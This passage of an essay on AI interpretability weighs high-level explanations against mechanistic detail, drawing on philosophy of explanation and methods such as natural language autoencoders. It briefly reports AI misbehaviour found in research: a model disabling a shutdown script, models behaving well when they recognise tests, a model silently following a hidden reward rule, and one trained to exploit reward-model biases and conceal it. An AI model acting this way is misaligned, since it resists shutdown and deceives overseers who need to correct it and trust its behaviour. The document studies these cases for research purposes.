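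They advise choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. The team had found a fault, explained it in terms of the model's goals, and tested that explanation without examining the model's activations.

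They also give an example in which looking inside the model was essential. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than simpler ways of finding the direction.

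Gao's strongest argument concerns faults that don't show in behaviour. The work on emergent misalignment gives it some support, since the toxic persona feature was a sign of the problem while ordinary tests still found nothing. But Wang and colleagues found that sign using one set of features at one layer, without anything close to a complete account of GPT-4o. Nanda's team would hope for this kind of result. A model that was deliberately concealing something would be a harder test for both approaches, because its written reasoning might be misleading and its developers might not know which behaviour to look for when choosing features.

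## Explanations in high-level concepts and the reasoning they support

Most people who deal with an AI model will never repair one. A pharmacist deciding whether to trust a model's comparison of doses, or a regulator assessing whether a lender's system is fair, instead needs an explanation she can reason with. Testing the common claim that high-level explanations "support reasoning" in this way requires first saying what the explanation should enable someone to do.

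A high-level explanation should let a user predict the model's output on inputs she hasn't tried. If she knows that a model compares quantities by weighing the numerals against the units, she can expect it to have trouble comparing 950 mg with 1 g. The explanation should also let her answer what-if questions, such as what the model would have answered if both doses had been in milligrams. Answering these is harder than prediction. Someone who notices that a lender's system rejects applicants from one postcode can predict its decisions well without knowing whether moving would help an applicant.

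She should be able to apply the explanation to another model, at least as a guess to check. From "It went by the numerals", she can work out what to try on a different model, but the position of an attention head in the first model is almost no help in understanding the second. Finally, she should be able to judge whether the reason was good. If a model answers that 1,500 mg is more than 1 g only because 1,500 is a bigger number than 1, it is right for a bad reason, and she would be wise not to rely on that reasoning.

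People can feel that an explanation has helped them when it hasn't, so testing their predictions is better than asking them whether it helped. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They used one classifier that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from facts such as age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants predicted a classifier's outputs, studied explanations of some examples, and then predicted again on inputs without explanations. In a second test, they predicted what the classifier would do when the researchers altered an input. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that participants couldn't score well just by working out the correct answer themselves.

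One study collected more than 2,000 responses on five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in very few cases. One method, LIME, estimates how much each part of the input pushed the output one way or the other. It raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data. It had no clear effect on the film reviews, even though it highlighted ordinary English words there, so familiar vocabulary is evidently not enough to make an explanation helpful. Participants' ratings of the explanations also did not predict which ones helped them.

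### Beliefs, goals and probabilities

People usually explain someone's behaviour by citing that person's beliefs and desires. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should explain AI systems in the same terms. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it is hot, wanting it to be hot, or assigning a probability of 0.5 to its being hot.

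Chalmers thinks a list of the concepts active in a system would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of propositions would not be enough either. A lending system might represent that members of a certain group are often denied loans, and a regulator would need to know whether this was one of its beliefs or one of its goals. If she knew both, she could predict its actions from the rule that a system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. She could also work out what it would do with the same goal and a different belief.

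Some people object that AI systems have no minds and so cannot believe or want anything. Chalmers replies that such explanations don't require minds. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and researchers can define "generalized" attitudes that require no more than this. Others object that a description of the algorithm could predict everything a system does without mentioning attitudes. Chalmers accepts this and expects such descriptions to predict better in many cases. But they may be too complicated for people to follow, they wouldn't give the system's reasons, and they might miss patterns that hold across many algorithms.

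Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would take a model's full computational state and list the model's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement held with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the log would include only the active or most significant attitudes. Chalmers would also like it to link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and to the mechanisms responsible for it.

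Nobody has built such a system, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. One obstacle is that philosophers have no complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another. Most theories appeal to what the state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception, as when a neuron responds to edges, but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. Many theories also make the content of a belief depend on the system's surroundings. If they are right, even perfect knowledge of the network would not be enough to determine what it believes.

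Each of the available tools supplies part of what a log would need. Researchers used causal tracing to edit a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", though a model that believed the tower was in Rome would be expected to. Probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations, have done better. In a network that played the board game Othello, researchers read off whether a square held a black tile and changed the activity to the pattern for a white one. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board. To train those probes, however, the researchers had to know the true position of every tile, and few real situations are documented that completely.

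Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody thought to look for, but these usually resemble concepts more than propositions, and some may not even be concepts. Chalmers discusses a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. Since people can flatter without thinking about flattery, the feature may reflect a trait of the model rather than something the model represents. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer. The regulator needs a dependable way to tell goals from beliefs, and none of these methods provides one yet.

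### Translating activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that produces whole sentences about a model's internal states. The method trains two language models together. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one position in a text and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction.

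Both begin as copies of the model under study. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train the pair on summaries of the texts that produced the activations. They score reconstructions as 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The second stage of training does not directly reward a description for being true.

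The descriptions have nevertheless been useful. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The high-level explanation had led to a correct prediction about something outside the network.

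They also tested the descriptions by intervening on the model. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't tell the model which number to write, so the result suggests that the text had captured something that influenced the choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

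The researchers also tested whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that it did in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned being evaluated. When the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. They warn against reading this rate as the model's degree of belief, since it depends on how many positions they sample.

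As training went on, graders also got better at using the descriptions to recover facts that the activations probably contained, though on one task the score rose only from 83% to 86%. The graders were apparently language models, so these results don't show whether the descriptions help people predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal found that earlier kinds of explanation rarely helped people do this.

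### Do the sentences describe the network?

The verbalizer can make false claims about the passage the model is reading. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, although claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the passage, but a claim that the model suspects a trick can't be checked this way.

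Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can pick out one guest at a party even if his glass contains lemonade.

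The verbalizer may also be reporting its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods on six sets of factual questions. With the better method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from another copy's activations, and also 64% when it read the original text without any activations. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 61% and 68%. A benchmark of this kind therefore can't show that a method reads anything from the network beyond the input. When the researchers arranged for the verbalizer to know things that the other model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge.

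Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, but their result raises a doubt about one of the most impressive uses of them. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents given a natural language autoencoder could discover why it behaved this way without access to its training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help them. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it retained traces of the same invented research. Its references to reward-model bias might have come from those traces rather than from the activations it was describing. The source may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what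 the model has learned, but it should matter to someone who wants to know why the model put chocolate in a particular recipe.

Researchers disagree about whether further training makes invented claims worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions of three other families of models became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained unsupported details. The researchers limited the growth of those details by training descriptions to distinguish ranges of possible activations instead of reproducing a single one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reported a reduction in false claims, through changes such as using several layers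 and positions, and found that long training could make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a second method, the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a verbalizer. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the model's later outputs, then average the results over 1,000 prompts to get one fixed matrix (a table of numbers). Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's final step gives a score for every word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring ones are those that the activation would make the model more likely to say, on average across contexts.

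Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. At intermediate layers the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an equal amount of "ant" and changed nothing else. The model then answered 6. The experiment answers a what-if question about the model's reasoning. In 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

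The "ant" component might have worked only because it already contained some of "6". A test of this compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network, typically by about 17%, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

Even a correct readout can mislead. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After researchers swapped it for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. So the word helps explain the choice of author but not the language of the continuation, and someone who saw only the readout couldn't tell. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using these representations could still speak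 fluently and recall simple facts, but lost more complex abilities.

The lens is less likely than a verbalizer to produce claims with no basis in the activations, because it applies a fixed calculation to them. But it gives only a list of single words. The list might include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, which is the shortcoming Chalmers finds in lists of concepts. The autoencoder produces full sentences, which can express those relations but are more likely to contain fabricated claims.

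### Can a paragraph explain terabytes of weights?

Some critics doubt that any explanation short enough to understand could be adequate. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A leading model's abilities are stored in its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
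3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a vastly simpler model.
4. A paragraph must therefore leave out most of the behaviour, including unusual cases that no simple rule covers.
5. Dangers often arise in unusual cases, so the explanation is of little use for safety.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, since a terabyte is a billion kilobytes. The third is plausible if "the model's behaviour" means everything the model does, but people who ask for an explanation only want answers to a chosen set of questions. The formula that Sasaki and colleagues found for comparisons of quantities fits into a paragraph. That doesn't show that the model is needlessly large, because the formula can't translate a letter or write a program. The fourth step is therefore true, but it doesn't matter when the omitted behaviour lies outside the chosen questions.

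The fifth step is more troublesome, because unusual cases can also arise among the inputs an explanation covers. A pharmacist who has learned the rule about numerals and units may meet a unit on which the rule fails, and the explanation may have made her less alert to the exception. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that explaining leads people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. An explanation should therefore come with the range of inputs on which someone has tested it. That makes it safer to use, but it doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought to ask about.

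Hendrycks and Hiscott favour high-level explanations. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules, and they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, such as those related to honesty. But describing a pattern as "honesty" also compresses an enormous network into something a person can grasp, and that description will have exceptions too. Their argument counts against a complete and readable account built up from circuits, but if it ruled out every short explanation, it would also rule out the kind they prefer.

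### Do people have the right words?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) raises a different problem, starting from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and people still don't understand the general idea behind it. In chess, Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

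Some high-level concepts surely match the model's representations, but the lens experiments suggest that not all do. "Spider" and "ant" matched well enough that swapping them changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Swaps between number words worked much less well. The Anthropic researchers don't know whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or has representations of them that don't match the words.

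Hewitt and colleagues argue that using a familiar word for an unfamiliar concept misleads people. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People who hear that name will assume that the neuron responds to whatever they would call sentiment, especially if they are researchers who hope to find human-like concepts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may always be possible to explain the differences in ordinary words, but they think the description would often be too cumbersome to use. If people had no word for "house" and had to describe one each time, they would find it hard to talk about houseboats.

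Some researchers conclude that people and machines need new words in common. As a demonstration, they trained new entries for a language model's vocabulary without changing its weights. Two entries stood for human concepts, the length of an answer and the diversity of a set of answers, and using them in a prompt changed the model's answers accordingly. Another stood for what the model treats as a good answer, and researchers can use it in prompts to see what kind of answer that is.

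Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a name alone is not an explanation. Zednik imagines a lending system with an internal category that roughly means "foolhardy". If the bank tells a rejected applicant that she was foolhardy, she may send evidence of her caution, which won't help if the category tracks something else. An invented word for the category would prevent that mistake, but she couldn't tell whether the rejection was fair until someone explained, in words she already knew, what puts a person in that category.

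## Why leaving out detail can improve an explanation

Some philosophers argue that leaving out detail can make an explanation better, or at least no worse, even for someone who could take in all of it. Their examples are about pegs, rabbits and pigeons, but their arguments apply equally to the choice between explaining a network's behaviour in features and explaining it in concepts. If they are right, it is a mistake to assume that the real explanation of a model's answer lies in its weights and activations, and that people settle for concepts only because that explanation is too long to read.

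### A peg, a rabbit and a pigeon

*Levels of Explanation Reconceived* (Potochnik, 2010) describes an example of Hilary Putnam's. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole with 1-inch sides. A cubic peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. A fine explanation gives the position of every atom in the peg and the board, and shows by calculation that no path the atoms could take leads through the round hole. A coarse explanation says that the peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner and the round hole only 1 inch. The coarse explanation identifies the shape and size of the peg and hole as what decides the outcome, so it holds for any rigid material, whether wood or steel. It also shows how to make the peg fit, which is to round off its corners.

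Alan Garfinkel gives the example of a rabbit eaten by a fox. The detailed explanation is that the rabbit passed through the area where a particular fox could catch it. The less detailed explanation is that there were a lot of foxes. Bradley's *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* quotes Garfinkel's objection that the detailed explanation only explains why this fox, rather than another, ate the rabbit. Someone who asks why the rabbit died rather than survived needs to know that there were many foxes, because a rabbit that escaped one would probably have met another.

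In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It pecks at a scarlet card. We could explain this by saying that the card was scarlet or that it was red. Both explanations seem true, but someone who hears only the first might expect the pigeon to ignore a crimson card.

Many philosophers have used cases like these to defend high-level explanations in general. Potochnik's account of their reasoning comes to roughly this:

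1. A high-level property can take many low-level forms. A peg can be square whatever the exact arrangement of its atoms.
2. A high-level explanation therefore applies to more cases than a low-level one.
3. An explanation that applies to more cases gives less information about each. This draws attention to what it does mention and suggests that nothing else matters.
4. In a good high-level explanation, nothing else does matter to the outcome.
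5. Such an explanation is therefore better than its low-level rival.

This argument works well for the peg example, but its second step fails for the rabbit example. Potochnik points out that the number of foxes in an area depends on where all the foxes are, so "there were a lot of foxes" is not a coarser description of "this fox was close enough". A lone fox can catch a rabbit, and a rabbit can survive among many foxes, so each explanation covers cases that the other doesn't.

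An explanation can also be too general. If a room gets dark, the most general explanation is that someone switched off the light or drew the curtains, or the bulb burned out, or night was falling, or a storm was coming. This explanation fits almost every dark room, but it doesn't tell anyone why this particular room got dark. Defenders of high-level explanation therefore need a way to decide how much detail to leave out.

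### Just enough detail

Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means that it should contain enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, gives the exact definition, which has two conditions:

- If something more general than the cause had been present without the cause itself, the effect would not have happened.
- If the cause had been present without some more specific version of it, the effect would still have happened.

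"Red" meets both conditions. "Scarlet" fails the first because the pigeon would still have pecked at a red card that wasn't scarlet, and "coloured" fails the second because the pigeon would have ignored a coloured card that wasn't red.

Woodward adapts the idea to variables, each of which can take several values. In his theory, one variable causes another if at least one intervention on the first would change the second. This standard is lenient enough to make "the scarlet colour caused the peck" true, since changing the card from scarlet to blue would have prevented the peck. He therefore uses proportionality only to rank causal claims that already count as true. Other things being equal, he prefers the explanation that shows more fully how the effect depends on its causes.

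Suppose the pigeon might see any of four cards. The table compares what it does with what one would predict from three different variables.

| Card | What the pigeon does | Prediction from "scarlet or not" | Prediction from "red or not" | Prediction from the exact shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks |
| Crimson | Pecks | Doesn't peck (wrong) | Pecks | Pecks |
| Blue | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |
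| Green | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |
| Number of values | | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Classifying the cards as "scarlet or not" groups the crimson card with the blue and green ones, which gives the wrong prediction for crimson. Classifying them as "red or not" gives the right prediction for all four cards with two values. Using the exact shade also gives the right predictions, but it requires four values and a rule that specifies which of them lead to pecking.

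Woodward says only that "red or not" is no worse than the exact shade, even though both show the whole pattern and "red or not" does so more economically. An earlier version of his criterion counted it as a fault if some changes in the cause made no difference to the effect. He dropped that requirement because of an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It would be strange to fault "Y is 6 because X is 3" just because 22 would have had the same result. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, isn't convinced that this example should stop anyone from preferring "red" to a list of shades.

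### When further detail makes no difference

"No worse" may sound like faint praise, but a coarse variable earns it only if the world cooperates. Woodward calls the necessary fact conditional irrelevance. Low-level variables are irrelevant to an effect, given a high-level variable, if all of the following hold:

- Some interventions on the high-level variable change the effect.
- Some interventions on the low-level variables change the effect.
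- Once an intervention has fixed the high-level variable, no further change to the low-level variables that is consistent with its value changes the effect.

The pigeon's cards meet all three conditions. Changing a card from scarlet to blue changes both its shade and whether it is red, and the pigeon stops pecking. But changing the shade makes no difference to the pecking if the card stays red, as when scarlet becomes crimson, or stays non-red, as when blue becomes green.

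Conditional irrelevance requires that none of the differences among shades of red matter to the pecking. This is much stronger than the first step of the generality argument, which is only that a high-level property can take several low-level forms. Two shades can both count as red even if the pigeon responds to them differently.

The right level of description also depends on the behaviour being explained. If the pigeon pecked harder at scarlet than at crimson, "red" would still be enough to explain whether it pecked, but explaining how hard it pecked would require the shade.

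Real cases are rarely as clear-cut as the card example. Woodward discusses explaining the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas. For almost all arrangements of the molecules consistent with these quantities, the arrangement makes no further difference to the gas's large-scale behaviour, but there are exceptions. He still thinks it reasonable to leave the molecules out. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that if such details always mattered, nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks.

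Critics reply that a low-level explanation must still be better, because it can answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward answers that the extra questions are often about details that make no difference to the effect. He also argues that an explanation has to show how the effect depends on its causes, and that it isn't enough for the answer to follow in principle from a theory. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand why superconductivity happened, although he had helped create the theory that describes the electrons involved. He lacked an account of what superconductivity depends on, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later supplied.

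### Too fine or nearly empty

Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that proportionality can't pick out the level of explanation that scientists prefer. She was responding to Woodward's earlier, stricter version of proportionality, which she reads as requiring each value of the cause to match a different value of the effect.

Suppose a variable has only two values, "scarlet" and "blue" (her own example uses scarlet and cyan). The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at blue, so the match is perfect, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer the variable "red or not". The same trick works for any effect, by pairing the exact state of affairs that led to it with any exact state of affairs that would have prevented it.

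Requiring a cause variable to cover all the possibilities fixes the problem but, as Franklin-Hall points out, favours explanations that are too abstract. "Red or not" now beats the scarlet-and-blue variable, which leaves out crimson and green. But the pigeon might also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or applied an electric current to its cerebellum. A variable for whether any of these things happened, or the pigeon saw red, covers even more possibilities and so beats "red or not". By the same reasoning, an ecologist explaining a fall in the number of rabbits should say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that buried the young in their warrens, rather than just that there were more foxes. Franklin-Hall says explanations this abstract cause "explanatory hypoxia".

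She also considers whether the best explanation might balance covering every possibility against stability, which Woodward also values. A causal relationship is more stable when it depends on fewer background conditions. A red card makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and its visual pathway is intact, while food may need moving air to carry the smell. The long list of causes depends on all of these conditions together, so it is less stable than "red or not". But someone could write the conditions into the variable, as in "a red card in good light, or food in moving air, and so on". The resulting explanation covers every possibility and depends on no further conditions, but it amounts to saying that the pigeon pecked because something happened that makes it peck.

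Franklin-Hall traces the problem to how freely Woodward's theory lets people choose variables. She thinks the theory needs a further limit on that choice, which might come from metaphysics (only "natural" properties count) or from human interests (only things that people can manipulate count).

Blanchard replies that no such limit is needed. He distinguishes alternatives, such as scarlet and crimson, from distinct causes, such as a red card and a tickle. A card can't be both scarlet and crimson, but a pigeon can encounter a red card and a tickle at once.

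Moving from the scarlet-and-blue variable to "red or not" adds only alternatives and loses no information, since the new explanation still implies that swapping the scarlet card for a blue one would have prevented the peck. Moving from "red or not" to the long list does lose information, because it adds distinct causes. Someone who knows only that the pigeon saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle can't tell whether changing the card would have been enough to prevent the peck. Blanchard therefore thinks a good explanation should cover the alternatives to the cause it cites, but needn't cover every other cause.

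So far, this shows only that the long list is no better. To show that it is worse, he adds a principle of specificity. Mentioning food suggests that withholding it might have prevented the peck, although there was none to withhold. He makes the same point about a window that Suzy breaks by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, when any speed above 3 would have broken it. "She threw it faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than the exact speed, but adding "or a bomb went off nearby" makes it worse.

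Woodward's own reply is to keep the causes as separate variables. Unlike a single merged variable, separate variables can show that a blindfold would stop red cards from making a pigeon peck but wouldn't change the effect of tickling. His reply suits general questions about what makes pigeons peck, whereas Blanchard's suits questions about one particular peck.

These replies deal well with the long list and show why generality was the wrong aim. An explanation that mentions every possible cause is as general as it can be, but nobody can use it to work out what to change. But the replies work only if we already know which possibilities are alternatives. The meanings of colour words settle this for colours, while settling it for the parts of a neural network takes more work.

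### Leaving detail out of the rule

Bradley thinks both sides have overlooked the distinction between an explanation's base, which states what happened, and its link, a general rule connecting what happened to the outcome. Removing detail from the "if" part of the link makes the link more informative. "If the card is red, the pigeon pecks" covers every case that "If the card is scarlet, the pigeon pecks" covers, and more. But removing detail from the base makes it less informative. The best explanation of the peck is therefore that the card was scarlet and the pigeon pecks at anything red.

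Bradley applies this to an example from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in which Bob coughs and the conductor of an orchestra is annoyed. Some people would leave Bob out of the explanation because anyone's cough would have had the same effect, while others would name him because he was the one who coughed. On Bradley's view, a good explanation says both that Bob coughed and that any cough annoys the conductor.

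He also thinks that the supposedly fine-grained explanations in some of the standard cases fail because they leave out too much. If a sealed glass of boiling water cracks, "the water was boiling" is a better explanation than "this molecule hit the glass hard", which ignores all the other molecules. Garfinkel's fine-grained explanation likewise mentions only one fox. An explanation that gave the positions of the rabbit and 200 foxes, and contrasted them with a situation with only nine foxes, would explain the rabbit's death well.

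Bradley accepts that if more information about what happened is always better, an explanation of Socrates' death is improved by adding that he held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. He says this seems wrong only because people have limited time and attention, which affects how useful an explanation is to them but not how good it is. That is hard to accept if the purpose of an explanation is to help someone decide whether to trust a model. A complete statement of what happened inside a large network would include billions of numbers, most of them useless to the person deciding. Still, the distinction between quality and usefulness suggests a sensible approach, in which engineers keep a detailed record of the activations and state the model's rule in terms of concepts.

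### Different levels for different questions

According to Potochnik, Jackson and Pettit are pluralists who think that an explanation is sometimes valuable for its generality and sometimes for its specificity. An usher who wants to stop the noise needs to know that Bob coughed, while a friend who suspects the conductor of holding a grudge against Bob needs to know that the conductor would have been annoyed by anyone who coughed. Each explanation would be a poor answer to the other person's question, so neither makes the other redundant.

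Potochnik is a pluralist too, but she doubts that explanations become more general at each higher level. Her main example is evolution. One kind of explanation describes how the environment favours a trait. A single model of this kind accounts for the age at which animals of many species begin to reproduce, even though different genes are involved. Another kind describes how genes spread through a population. A single genetic model can show how a useful trait that depends on two genes evolves, regardless of what in the environment makes it useful. Each model is general in a different respect because it leaves out what the other describes.

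One reason leaving out detail can improve an explanation is that high-level properties often depend on more than a low-level explanation mentions. When someone puts a dollar into a vending machine and gets a candy bar, the event is a purchase partly because similar notes circulate as money and the machine is working as its owner intended. A description of how the dollar and the candy moved would omit those facts. If a castaway threw her last dollar to the wind just as her companion handed her a candy bar, nobody would have bought anything.

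Higher-level explanations of networks aren't always more general either, as the broad but low-level account of induction heads shows.

Some researchers have tried to measure how well a cause fits its effect. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) builds on a proposal by Griffiths and colleagues and treats one generalisation as more explanatory than another if it answers a wider range of what-if questions. The four cards allow a simple calculation of fit. If each card is equally likely, whether the pigeon pecks is as uncertain as a coin toss, which information theory counts as 1 bit. Learning whether the card is red removes all of that uncertainty, while learning whether it is scarlet removes only about 0.3 bits. Learning the exact shade also removes the full bit, but a shade takes 2 bits to specify, so half of that information is irrelevant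 to the pecking.

These figures depend on which cards the pigeon is likely to see. If nobody shows it the crimson card, "scarlet or not" predicts the pecking perfectly and seems just as good as "red or not". Similarly, an explanation of a network might seem to contain the right amount of detail only because the tests left out the inputs that would have revealed what was missing.

### Features or concepts?

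Nobody can work out the behaviour of a bulldozer, one of Woodward's examples, from its quarks. Neural networks differ from such examples because anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can calculate its answer, and recalculate it after changing any activation. Feynman, by contrast, had a theory but couldn't derive the result he wanted to explain. The better justification for high-level explanations of networks is therefore that each run gives the result for only one what-if case, not that the low-level calculation is impossible. To see a pattern across cases, someone has to find a variable that summarises the results, as "red" summarises the pigeon's responses to many shades.

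Whether the variable in an explanation should be a concept or a feature depends on which contrast the person is asking about and which details are irrelevant to it. Suppose someone asks why a model chose 110 cm rather than 1.2 m as the longer length, and the answer is that the cue from the numerals outweighed the cue from the units. If this is the whole explanation, a large enough change in the strength of either cue should change the answer, while changing other activations without affecting the cues should not. Sasaki and colleagues changed the strength of the cues, and the answers shifted. This supports the claim that the cues matter, but only changing other activations while leaving the cues alone could show that nothing else does. The theory of causal abstraction turns this requirement into a formal test.

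If the explanation passed, a list of the neurons involved would add nothing to the answer to that question, but it could still be essential for answering another. Suppose an engineer finds that disabling one attention head corrects the mistake but disabling the head next to it doesn't, and she wants to know why. An explanation that mentions only the two cues can't account for the difference, because it doesn't distinguish between the heads.

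A concept can also cause one thing a model does and not another. For example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed a model's choice of author but not the language in which it continued a passage. A concept can also explain much of a behaviour but not all of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to recognise a name explains many of its refusals, but switching on its features for unfamiliar names didn't make it refuse to answer about Michael Jordan. Whether the model recognises a name may therefore be too coarse a variable, because it matters which features are active and how strongly. Woodward thinks facts about the brain probably make a similar difference in psychology, even when all the psychological facts are fixed. In such cases he recommends a mixed explanation that keeps the high-level variables and adds whichever low-level ones still matter.

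Blanchard's distinction suggests some caution about grouping features. Two features can be active at the same time, so they are more like a red card and a tickle than like two shades of red. If a researcher groups five features into a supernode and says that the supernode caused the output, a reader may assume that suppressing any of the five would have changed the output, when perhaps only one of them affected it on that prompt. The grouping is safer if the features affect the output only through their combined strength, because then it doesn't matter which features supplied that strength.

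Ignoring rare exceptions, as Woodward is willing to do for gases, is also risky in explanations of AI models. The molecules of a gas almost never fall into an exceptional arrangement by chance, but people who write jailbreaks deliberately search for inputs that make a model depart from its usual behaviour. A detail that makes no difference on ordinary prompts may therefore matter a great deal on jailbreak prompts.

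## How to test a high-level explanation against the network

To test the claim that a model misjudges lengths because a cue from the numerals outweighs a cue from the units, an engineer has to change the cues. But she will find only activations in the network, so she first needs a rule that matches activations to the strength of each cue.

The theory of causal abstraction defines what such a rule has to achieve. Researchers developed it to relate detailed causal models to simpler ones and have used it to study weather patterns and human brains. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies it to neural networks.

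### Two routes to the same state

The network, L, and the high-level explanation, H, are both causal models, so we can calculate what either would do after an intervention. An alignment map, τ, translates states of the network into values of the high-level variables, and a second rule, ω, translates interventions.

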